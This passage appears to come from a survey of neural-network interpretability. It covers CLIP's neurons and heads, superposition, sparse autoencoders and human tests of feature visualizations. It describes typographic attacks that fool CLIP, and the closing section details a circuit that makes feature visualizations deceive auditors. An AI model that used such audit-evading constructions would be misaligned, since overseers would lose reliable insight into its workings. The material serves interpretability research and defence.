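f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

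Here g(x) is the activity in the earlier layer, f is the neuron's response to that activity, w is the theme classifier's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is ordinary feature visualization. The second adds a bonus for activity that both fits the theme and helps excite the neuron. The resulting pictures are much clearer, but the researcher picks the theme, so a picture of a face isn't evidence that the neuron responds more strongly to faces than to other themes.

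The team sorted many neurons into families, such as emotions, religions, art styles, brands and seasons, and estimated that about 4% of neurons represent regions of the world, or up to 8% on a looser definition. OpenAI's announcement also lists three neurons that appear to count. But Radford and colleagues had found that CLIP was poor at counting objects in artificial scenes, so a neuron's label is not a reliable guide to what the network can do well.

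Examining CLIP's neurons revealed some offensive associations. OpenAI reported a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. These discoveries are useful to an auditor, who might not have thought to test for such associations, but the auditor would still have to test the network's behaviour. Goh and colleagues cautioned that a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make the network prejudiced. For example, a neuron that detects hate speech could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

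### Adding neurons together

To see how CLIP's neurons contribute to an answer, the team trained a classifier on them to label ImageNet photographs, forcing most of the classifier's weights to zero. The classifier used only about three neurons per class, and its top five labels included the right one for 56.4% of images.

The team calls this accuracy poor, but the classifier uses only about 3,000 weights. RN50x4 has about 2,560 neurons in its final convolutional layer, so a full linear classifier for 1,000 classes would need about 2.56 million. The remaining weights are easy to interpret. A dog neuron supports Siberian husky and border collie, and a neuron for string instruments supports violin and banjo. The classes roughly follow ImageNet's hierarchy, which CLIP never saw in training.

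The missing accuracy matters, though. A linear classifier with unrestricted weights on the same model got 74.2% of images right on its first guess alone. A reader who understands three neurons per class therefore understands a much weaker classifier than CLIP's neurons can support. InceptionV1's small weights raised the same problem.

Goh and colleagues also traced how CLIP connects neurons to sentences. They approximated the match between an image and a sentence as:

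score = (x · W t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

Here x is the activity of the image neurons, t is the text embedding and W is a fixed table of weights. For any given sentence, W t therefore gives one weight for each image neuron. Applying this to phrases such as "I am feeling bored" and keeping only a few neurons produced sums like these:

- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- jealous = success + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
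- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

CLIP has fewer emotion neurons than English has words for emotions, and these sums suggest that it represents many emotions by combining neurons. When the team artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each sum while CLIP processed a blank image, the score for the corresponding emotion word rose. This is causal evidence for only one neuron in each sum, and the sums look neat partly because the team removed some neurons by hand. Some sums also contained troubling associations. "Confident" included a neuron for being overweight, and "pressured" included one for Asian culture.

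### Written words that override objects

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, someone might be able to fool CLIP by labeling an object with the wrong name. The team stuck handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed CLIP's classification. For example, CLIP classified an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod. The team called this a typographic attack.

Voss then measured how often such attacks work. She overlaid the same text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same positions. An attack succeeded if its target became the top class, and images that were already in the target class didn't count. These are some of the results:

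| Added text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team found the "shark" attack by searching through class names, but found the other three by looking for neurons that were sensitive to text. A finance neuron, for instance, responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". It would be hard to guess from the label "piggy bank" that dollar signs could make CLIP classify a dog as one, so studying neurons revealed a failure that testers might otherwise have missed. It didn't reveal the general weakness, though, because Radford had already noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks.

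Some readers objected to calling these results mistakes. A photo of an apple with a note reading "iPod" shows the fruit and the word, and a list of single-word labels has no option for both. Demonstrations soon showed that more careful prompts greatly reduced the errors, which suggests that CLIP still represents the apple.

That is a good reply to the zero-shot examples, but it doesn't explain the success rates in the table. Those come from linear classifiers attached directly to the image side, which use no prompts. The weakness has also persisted. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies such attacks on household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which written words reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

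### What the neuron labels leave out

OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but couldn't find one, and the city didn't seem to break down into neurons for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". They guessed that the information is stored as a direction across many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis would allow, or in some more complicated shape.

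Even if every label were correct, a list of CLIP's neurons would omit things that CLIP can recognize, including most of the people it recognizes, who have no neuron of their own. For example, CLIP represents Mike Pence partly with the Trump neuron.

The team also struggled to get feature visualization working on the largest CLIP models and didn't know why. This was a bad sign for a method that was supposed to help researchers name neurons in ever larger networks.

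The study was also much shallower than the work on curves. It mostly describes what neurons in the final convolutional layer respond to and how later steps use them. It doesn't trace how earlier layers build a Spider-Man neuron from edges, letters and faces. Olah had argued for InceptionV1 that a neuron's weights are its real definition and its picture is just a name, and by that standard the study named CLIP's neurons without defining them.

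### From neurons to attention heads

Later researchers mostly studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image, plus one extra list, the class token, that becomes the output. Each layer has several attention heads that copy information between these lists, and each head weights the patches separately.

Many of these studies use OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained largely on the LAION-2B dataset. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* notes that this dataset was filtered using OpenAI's CLIP models. Features that appear in both CLIP and OpenCLIP are therefore weaker evidence for universality than features shared by two unrelated networks.

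Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that a transformer's output is a sum of contributions from its layers and heads. They replaced each layer's direct contribution with its average and measured how much accuracy fell. Only the last four attention layers had much effect.

Each head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so the researchers could describe it with sentences. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 short image descriptions written mostly by ChatGPT. It picks the description that accounts for the most variation in the head's output, subtracts that part, and repeats. Some heads turned out to have an obvious specialty:

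| Head | Some of the top descriptions |
| --- | --- |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Photographs taken in Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro |
| Layer 22, head 1 | A semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Photographs with the letters V, F and D |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Six subjects, four people, the number 3 |

Keeping just the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express, and replacing all other contributions with their averages, lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 72.77%.

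They also used the labels to reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, which often makes it misclassify a waterbird photographed on land. Removing the heads labelled as responding to location raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%. Part of that gain may have little to do with the labels, because removing random heads raised accuracy to 57.7% in the best of five trials. In a larger model, removing the location heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

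The location heads suggest an answer to the San Francisco puzzle. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower, one head's output pointed most strongly toward "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the tower contributed most to that direction. A model can thus represent a city as a direction in a head's output without having a neuron for it. But these heads were in a different CLIP model, and Gandelsman and colleagues didn't look for San Francisco.

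Many heads remain hard to interpret. For example, the top descriptions for one head in layer 20 include a bowl, a laptop and "Nostalgic pathways". *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six models and found that larger ones were generally easier to interpret. This agrees with Olah's early expectation that better networks would be more readable. But Dravid and colleagues found that the share of neurons with no single clear meaning grows as models get larger. Heads and neurons may differ in this respect.

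#### Neurons in the transformer

Neurons in these models are harder to study, because they have almost no direct effect on the output, and when researchers remove one, others compensate. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead measured what each neuron contributes to the output through later attention heads. For any one neuron, this effect was significant for less than 2% of images. It was also simple enough to approximate as:

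effect on output ≈ strength (for this image) × direction (fixed for the neuron) + constant

Each neuron's fixed direction can be described in words, and the words for a single neuron often had unrelated meanings. One neuron's direction corresponded to both yachts and convertible cars. The descriptions needed 128 phrases per neuron to come close to CLIP's original accuracy, far too many for a short, readable label.

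The phrases did contain information about CLIP's mistakes. The researchers looked for concepts that shared neurons with the wrong answer, then had an image generator include those concepts in a picture. On average, 22.7 out of 100 pictures of dogs intended to pass as deer fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when the researchers chose the neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, between 5 and 8 out of 100 pictures fooled it. Gandelsman and colleagues did not analyse how neurons affect one another, so this work, like the 2021 study, explains what neurons do to the output but not how the network builds them.

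#### Finding the heads that read

The clearest progress has been on typographic errors. In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the class token at every layer. Information about the pictured object built up gradually, while information about written words appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

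They then looked for the heads responsible. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs, ranked heads by how much of their attention went to that area, and switched off heads in that order until accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point. The final set had 6 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and 59 of 576 in the largest. Without these heads, accuracy on images with misleading words rose by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model. The more the researchers made these heads attend to the image, the more written words influenced the answer.

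These results support the readers who said that CLIP still represents the apple. If a few heads can hide the object, the rest of the network must have kept a good deal of information about it.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled images. They trained a second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to break each head's output into features, and calculated how similar the images that activate each feature are to one another. Images that activate a cat feature look alike, but images that activate a feature for certain letters may have nothing else in common, so a head with unusually low similarity is probably a reading head. They also ranked heads by how much patches containing text contributed to each head's features. The two measures largely agreed in the last fifth of the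 network.

The table gives average accuracy over five models, first on ordinary images and then on three collections of photographs with misleading words:

| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
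| Liu and colleagues, text patches | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points. The average drop on ordinary images was a point or less, but the largest model dropped 2.9 points. Liu and colleagues reduced that drop to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also improved all five CLIP models it tested, with a drop of less than one percent.

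Researchers can now find and switch off the heads that carry information about written words to CLIP's output, which they could not do in 2021. They still haven't traced how the earlier layers recognize letters, or how the word "meow" becomes evidence for a Siamese cat.

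## Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The circuits team interprets a weight by labeling the two neurons it connects, but some neurons don't fit a single label. Olah and colleagues gave the example of 4e:55, a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* described polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project.

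The neuron first appeared in *Feature Visualization* in 2017. When optimization included a term that rewards differences between pictures, it produced two kinds of animal face and car bodies. The neuron might still have been detecting a single visual cue that cats and cars share, since a cat's eyes look a little like headlights.

Feature visualization can test whether the neuron responds only to a pair of shiny circles. If it did, nothing would push the picture towards whiskers or chrome. But the pictures included a complete cat's head with whiskers, furry legs, and the metal and corners of a car, so the team concluded that the neuron responds to cats and to cars as separate things.

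A neuron is polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated things. The dog-head neurons in mixed4c respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, but this doesn't make them polysemantic, because both are dogs' heads.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by checking whether the images that activate a neuron most fall into distinct groups. Because this method misses weak responses, there may be more polysemantic neurons than researchers have found.

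### Why one weight can stand for 25 connections

If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can read or edit one of those connections separately.

A weight between two polysemantic neurons is hard to interpret even when each neuron has only two meanings. Suppose a neuron for cats and cars has a weight of +0.8 to a later neuron for cars and dogs. That weight stands for four connections: cat to car, cat to dog, car to car, and car to dog. Perhaps only the car-to-car connection is useful, and negative weights from other neurons cancel the other three. Or perhaps the network uses two of the four. The weight is +0.8 in either case, so a reader would have to examine many other weights to find out. In a chain of three neurons with five meanings each, there are 125 possible paths.

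*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 increases with depth. This may partly explain why the Circuits team understood a smaller share of the later layers than of early vision, though the team may also have studied the later layers less.

Elhage and colleagues, a group mostly at the AI company Anthropic that included Olah, also explain that an auditor needs a list of all a network's features to establish that it has no circuit for some harmful behaviour. A list of neurons would be enough if every neuron had one meaning, but if features are spread over many neurons, an auditor could examine every neuron and still not have a list of the features.

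### The car circuit

A circuit for cars gave the team its best clue about why polysemantic neurons form. One neuron in mixed4c is a clean car detector. The weights into the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs, even though that layer could have had a clean car detector too.

The network separates cars from dogs in mixed4c and then mixes them again, so an inability to separate them does not explain the mixed neurons. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, so their claim is that mixing features lowers the network's error.

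They called the phenomenon superposition and suggested that a network that stores cars in its dog neurons has more neurons left for other features. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs by the pattern of activity across several neurons, as long as the two rarely appear in the same part of an image.

The circuit is good evidence that the mixing isn't simply a failure to tell cars from dogs, but weaker evidence that the mixing benefits the network. The neurons in the next layer start training from their own random weights, so they could have become mixed by accident even though their input represented cars and dogs separately. This is also a single example, and Olah and colleagues didn't measure whether the network would do worse if cars had their own neuron in that layer.

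### A model of superposition

A layer with m neurons can fit at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with m. A network could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, the features would interfere with one another, so that one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

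Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would actually produce this arrangement. They invented the features themselves, so they knew the right answer, which nobody knows for InceptionV1. Their model compresses a list of n feature values, x, into a smaller list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the model uses the same directions to store features and to read them back. The list b contains one bias per feature.

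Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much an error in that feature counts:

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In an image classifier, a floppy-ear detector might have high importance because so many categories are dogs. It would also be sparse, because most positions in most photographs don't contain a floppy ear.

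When just one feature is active, with a value of 1, the loss adds up over the possible features to:

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls when the model represents a feature well. The second sum, over all pairs of different features, is the interference. The dot product Wⱼ · Wᵢ is zero when the two directions are at right angles, positive when the angle between them is smaller, and negative when it is larger.

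Without ReLU, negative interference does as much harm as positive interference, and storing more than m features never helps. ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it does no harm while only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, though it weakens the real signals too.

#### Sparsity and importance

The simplest case has two features and one number to store them in. The model can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can use W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means the first feature is active, and a negative h means the second is. This fails only when both are active and cancel out.

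*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares dropping a feature with letting two features share a representation, when each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, so the expected loss is p. Sharing causes two errors whenever both features are active, so the expected loss is 2p².

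| Chance that each feature is active | Loss from dropping one | Loss from sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

So sharing becomes much more attractive as features become rarer. The table is for two equally important features. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, dropping it gives a loss of 0.1p, while sharing gives a loss of 1.1p² because it also damages the more important feature. Sharing is then better only if each feature is active less than about 9% of the time.

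Elhage and colleagues trained ten models for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The second feature was either ignored, stored in superposition or given the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the results were:

| Sparsity | What the model stored |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
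| 80% | The four most important features, in two opposite pairs |
| 90% | All five, arranged as a pentagon |

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a similar trade-off mathematically. In its model, the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between can share dimensions. Sharing is worthwhile only if the features' kurtosis, E[f⁴] / E[f²]², is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it meets this condition if it is active less than a third of the time.

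#### Three features in two dimensions

Three equally important features fit into two dimensions as a triangle, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The product of any two different directions is −0.5. With a bias of zero, the model recovers these values:

| Features | Stored as h | Before ReLU | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
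| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature is recovered exactly because ReLU removes the interference. Two equally active features are each recovered at half strength. When one of two active features is much weaker than the other, the weaker one disappears. Three equally active features cancel out, so no method of reading h could distinguish them from an empty image.

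The first stored number is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for either of the others, and the second has opposite signs for features 2 and 3. Someone who studied the two numbers separately would find both polysemantic, although the layer represents three distinct features.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. For the triangle, D = 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three features together fill two dimensions. Each feature in an opposite pair gets half a dimension, and each in a pentagon gets two fifths. In larger models, features clustered around such fractions. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their model.

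#### From stored numbers to neurons

Unlike InceptionV1's neurons, the stored numbers in this model can be negative, and the layer doesn't compute anything with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another model, with a ReLU on its hidden layer, to calculate the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features this way.

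When each feature was active 30% of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic. At frequencies between these extremes, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons, while less important features shared them. InceptionV1 has a similar mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer.

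The theory could also explain why polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers. Those layers detect things like floppy ears, which are rarer than edges, so their features should be sparser and share neurons more. This matches the observed increase well, but Elhage and colleagues designed their models to explain polysemantic neurons, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be.

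The experiments on related features in *Toy Models of Superposition* fit neuron 4e:55 less decisively. The models tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, and features that often occur together at right angles. This could explain why cats and cars share a neuron, since they rarely appear in the same photograph. Cat faces and cat legs often do, so they should be represented separately. But when the models had too few dimensions for that, they placed such features side by side, which could also explain the neuron. Because the theory allows both arrangements, it is hard to test on this one example.

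### Other ways for features to become mixed

Superposition requires more features than dimensions, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. If two features start out aligned with two neurons and their directions rotate by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Such a rotation is less likely to be the main cause of polysemanticity in a layer with ReLU, because applying ReLU to each neuron separately encourages features to line up with neurons. In their rotation experiment, Bau and colleagues also found that neurons match recognizable concepts better than rotated axes do.

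Polysemantic neurons may also arise by chance. Lecomte and colleagues studied small models with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Before training, random weights connect each feature slightly more strongly to some neurons than to others. Training can strengthen these differences, so two features that happen to start with strong connections to the same neuron may end up sharing it. As a rough illustration, if 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs would do so. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarizes this result as showing that polysemantic neurons can form even when neurons outnumber features.

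The cause matters because the remedies could conflict. Elhage and colleagues say that penalizing the hidden layer's total activity removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. However, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists this kind of pressure towards sparse activity among the causes of accidental mixing. If most polysemantic neurons are accidental, a different training method might remove them without making the network worse, whereas removing superposition would leave a network of the same size representing fewer features.

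CLIP's polysemantic neurons often had meanings that seemed related. One responded to both Philadelphia and the Philippines, and another to actors and velociraptors. The CLIP team called these neurons conjoined because their meanings overlap in one superficial respect, such as spelling, but otherwise differ.

The team suggested several possible explanations. The network might have confused the words early in training and kept the shared neuron after it learned to distinguish them. It might still confuse them in some cases, such as very large lettering. Or overlapping features might be easier to pack together, which would make conjoined neurons a form of superposition. The links could also be coincidences, since a neuron with many triggers is likely to have two that resemble each other in some way.

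More than one of these explanations could be true of the same network. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. The toy models show that superposition can happen and when it should help, but superposition is still a hypothesis for most of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders as a remedy

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into a larger one in which every neuron had a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues later described three ways to pursue a similar goal. Researchers could train a network without superposition, find the hidden features in an ordinary network after training, or reduce superposition during training and then look for the features that remained hidden.

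Finding features afterwards leaves the original network's performance alone, and it is the only one of the three that can help explain InceptionV1 as it already exists. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activity of all the layer's neurons at one position in the image (the toy model's h). Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, and b is a constant. There can be many more features than neurons, but most of the strengths should be zero for any given input.

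The SAE calculates each strength in one step, with weights uᵢ and a bias cᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(uᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Nobody labels the features in advance. The SAE learns the directions and the weights together by minimizing:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The second is the sparsity (L1) penalty, and λ sets its weight. In the basic version every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

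#### Why the penalty can find the right directions

An SAE can reconstruct activity well without identifying the features. In the triangle example, it could use the four directions along the axes: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). These reconstruct every activity exactly but explain nothing, because they only repeat the two original numbers.

If only one feature is active at a time, the three real directions have the lowest average penalty. Feature 2 produces the activity (−0.5, 0.87), which has a total strength of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 when written along the axes, but only 1 when written along feature 2's own direction. The same is true of feature 3, while feature 1 has a total of 1 either way.

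This argument weakens if features often appear together. Features 1 and 2 have a total strength of 2 when the SAE represents them separately. But their combined activity, (0.5, 0.87), has length 1, so an extra direction for the combination would halve the penalty. The SAE may then learn a feature for "1 and 2 together" even though the network has no separate feature for the combination. Shi and colleagues describe a related failure called absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some contexts. For example, a "dog" feature might not activate on huskies because the husky feature already covers them.

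SAEs could work even if superposition is not the right explanation, because they could also separate features that are mixed by rotation or accident, provided the features are sparse and each has a fixed direction. So a successful SAE doesn't show that superposition caused the mixing.

#### Choosing λ

An SAE can reconstruct the layer by copying its neurons if λ is zero, and it sets every strength to zero if λ is very large. Useful values are somewhere in between, and no value is correct for every layer. The choice of λ also changes which features appear. In one SAE for InceptionV1, a single feature responded to curves in two orientations, and raising λ weakened it and strengthened the two features that each responded to one of those orientations.

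The penalty also makes strengths too small, even when the direction is exactly right. If one feature has a true strength of 1, the SAE chooses f to minimize (1 − f)² + λf, which gives:

f = 1 − λ/2

With λ at 0.2, the answer is 0.9. Later designs reduce this shrinkage. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalizing total activation.

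Researchers also have to choose how many features the SAE can learn, and that number is not evidence of how many the network has. Some learned features may never activate, several may represent the same thing, and a larger SAE may split one feature into narrower ones.

#### The error left over

An SAE never reconstructs a real layer perfectly, and researchers call the remaining error dark matter. Shrinkage causes some of it. SAEs can also miss rare features, because these contribute little to the average error during training. The rest may come from structure that doesn't fit the SAE's format, such as information spread densely across the layer or features that follow a curve instead of a single direction.

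Larger SAEs usually leave less error, but the error may never reach zero. For one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B, a curve fitted to SAEs of different sizes levelled off with about 19% of the variation unexplained. That figure is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, and a better method might leave less unexplained.

The size of the error is also a poor guide to its importance. Reconstruction error gives the most weight to the parts of the activity that vary most, which may not be the parts that most affect the network's output.

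Even a perfect SAE would only identify the features, and researchers would still have to understand the weights between them. For a feature with direction p in one layer and a feature with direction q in the next, the connection is:

weight (p to q) = Σ pᵢ × weight (neuron i to neuron j) × qⱼ

The sum covers every pair of neurons in the two layers and ignores any ReLU between the two features. If each direction involves only one neuron, the sum reduces to a single weight, which is what the team read in the curve circuit. For features spread over many neurons, a researcher first has to calculate the connections, and the number of possible connections is the product of the two SAEs' sizes. Replacing 500 neurons in each of two layers with 4,000 features would raise the number of pairs from 250,000 to 16 million, although most of those connections might be negligible.

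## Tests and automation of neuron descriptions

Researchers have to describe what a feature detects, whether it is a single neuron or a direction found by an SAE. The circuits team mostly did this by looking at feature visualizations and dataset examples. From 2020 onward, other researchers tested how much people learn from these pictures and built programs to write the descriptions automatically.

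### Predicting a neuron from pictures

Someone who has studied good pictures of what a neuron responds to should be able to predict its response to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that produced very low activation. The participant then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, strongly activated the neuron. The reference images were either feature visualizations or ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline.

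Participants did better with the baseline photographs, choosing correctly 92% of the time, compared with 82% with feature visualizations. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. If people either know the answer or guess blindly, these scores imply they knew it in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with feature visualizations. The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second, with 23, found a wider gap, with 91% correct for photographs and 72% for feature visualizations. In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident.

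People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than people who weren't, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. The choice of neurons doesn't explain it either, since neurons that looked especially interpretable in the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* scored only slightly higher than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

The test favours photographs in one way, because the new images also came from ImageNet and so contained the same coincidences as the reference photographs. Neuron 4b:409, for example, detects dogs' heads, but someone who thought it detected snouts would still correctly pick the photograph with a dog in it. The task therefore doesn't measure whether people can tell a head detector from a snout detector, which feature visualization is supposed to help them do. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should help people understand how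 neurons behave on natural images. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour on familiar data, but an auditor may also need to know what causes a response. Participants also never saw both kinds of picture together, which is how the circuits team used them.

#### InceptionV1 against newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) with eight other networks. They recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units. About 76,000 responses passed their quality checks.

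The largest network, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million parameters, about 13 times as many as GoogLeNet. Some of the networks were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as references, all of them scored about 80%. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs scored lower. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. Zimmermann and colleagues also cite their group's 2021 study of causal understanding, in which feature visualizations again helped people no more than photographs did.

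This is evidence against Olah's early expectation that networks would become more readable as they approached human performance. It isn't decisive, because the study covers only single neurons, and a better network might have clear features spread over many of them.

The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the new photographs had the most extreme activations in all of ImageNet. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captions, the researchers also tried less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations. They kept the reference images as extreme as before. Scores fell sharply when the reference images were photographs and almost to chance when they were feature visualizations. Neurons that had been easy to predict often became hard to predict.

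People who have seen only the images that activate a neuron most strongly know little about how it responds to other images. The circuits team had tried to avoid this problem with curve detector 3b:379 by sampling images at every level of activation, but it did this for only a handful of neurons.

A high score doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning, either. The reference photographs for 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, would probably include both. A participant could match a new photograph of a car to the reference photographs of cars without working out what the neuron detects. This may be why scores had little relation to layer depth in most of the networks, including GoogLeNet, even though polysemantic neurons become more common in InceptionV1's later layers.

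Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They considered this infeasible as a routine method, particularly for comparing many networks, and published their data so that others could train programs to predict the human scores. In their own first attempts, neither how rarely a neuron fires nor how concentrated its activity is within an image predicted how well people understood it.

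### Rigged visualizations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer can make feature visualizations display almost anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with an output, A, that behaves like a feather neuron, F, on photographs but produces the visualization of a doughnut neuron, D. A classifier, E, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced by feature visualization. A simplified version is:

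B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant, such as 100. A photograph of feathers might give F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1. Then B is 0, C is 8 and A is 8, the same as the original feather neuron. During feature visualization, E is 0, which makes C zero and A equal to D, so gradient ascent on A produces an image of a doughnut.

A network can be modified to produce misleading feature visualizations while classifying photographs almost as accurately as before. This works because feature visualization starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph, so a classifier inside the network can tell the two apart. It did so correctly for 99.49% of test images. The researchers put a circuit with such a classifier behind every unit in the last layer and shuffled all the visualizations, which lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to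 68.7%. In another version, the visualizations showed the Mona Lisa.

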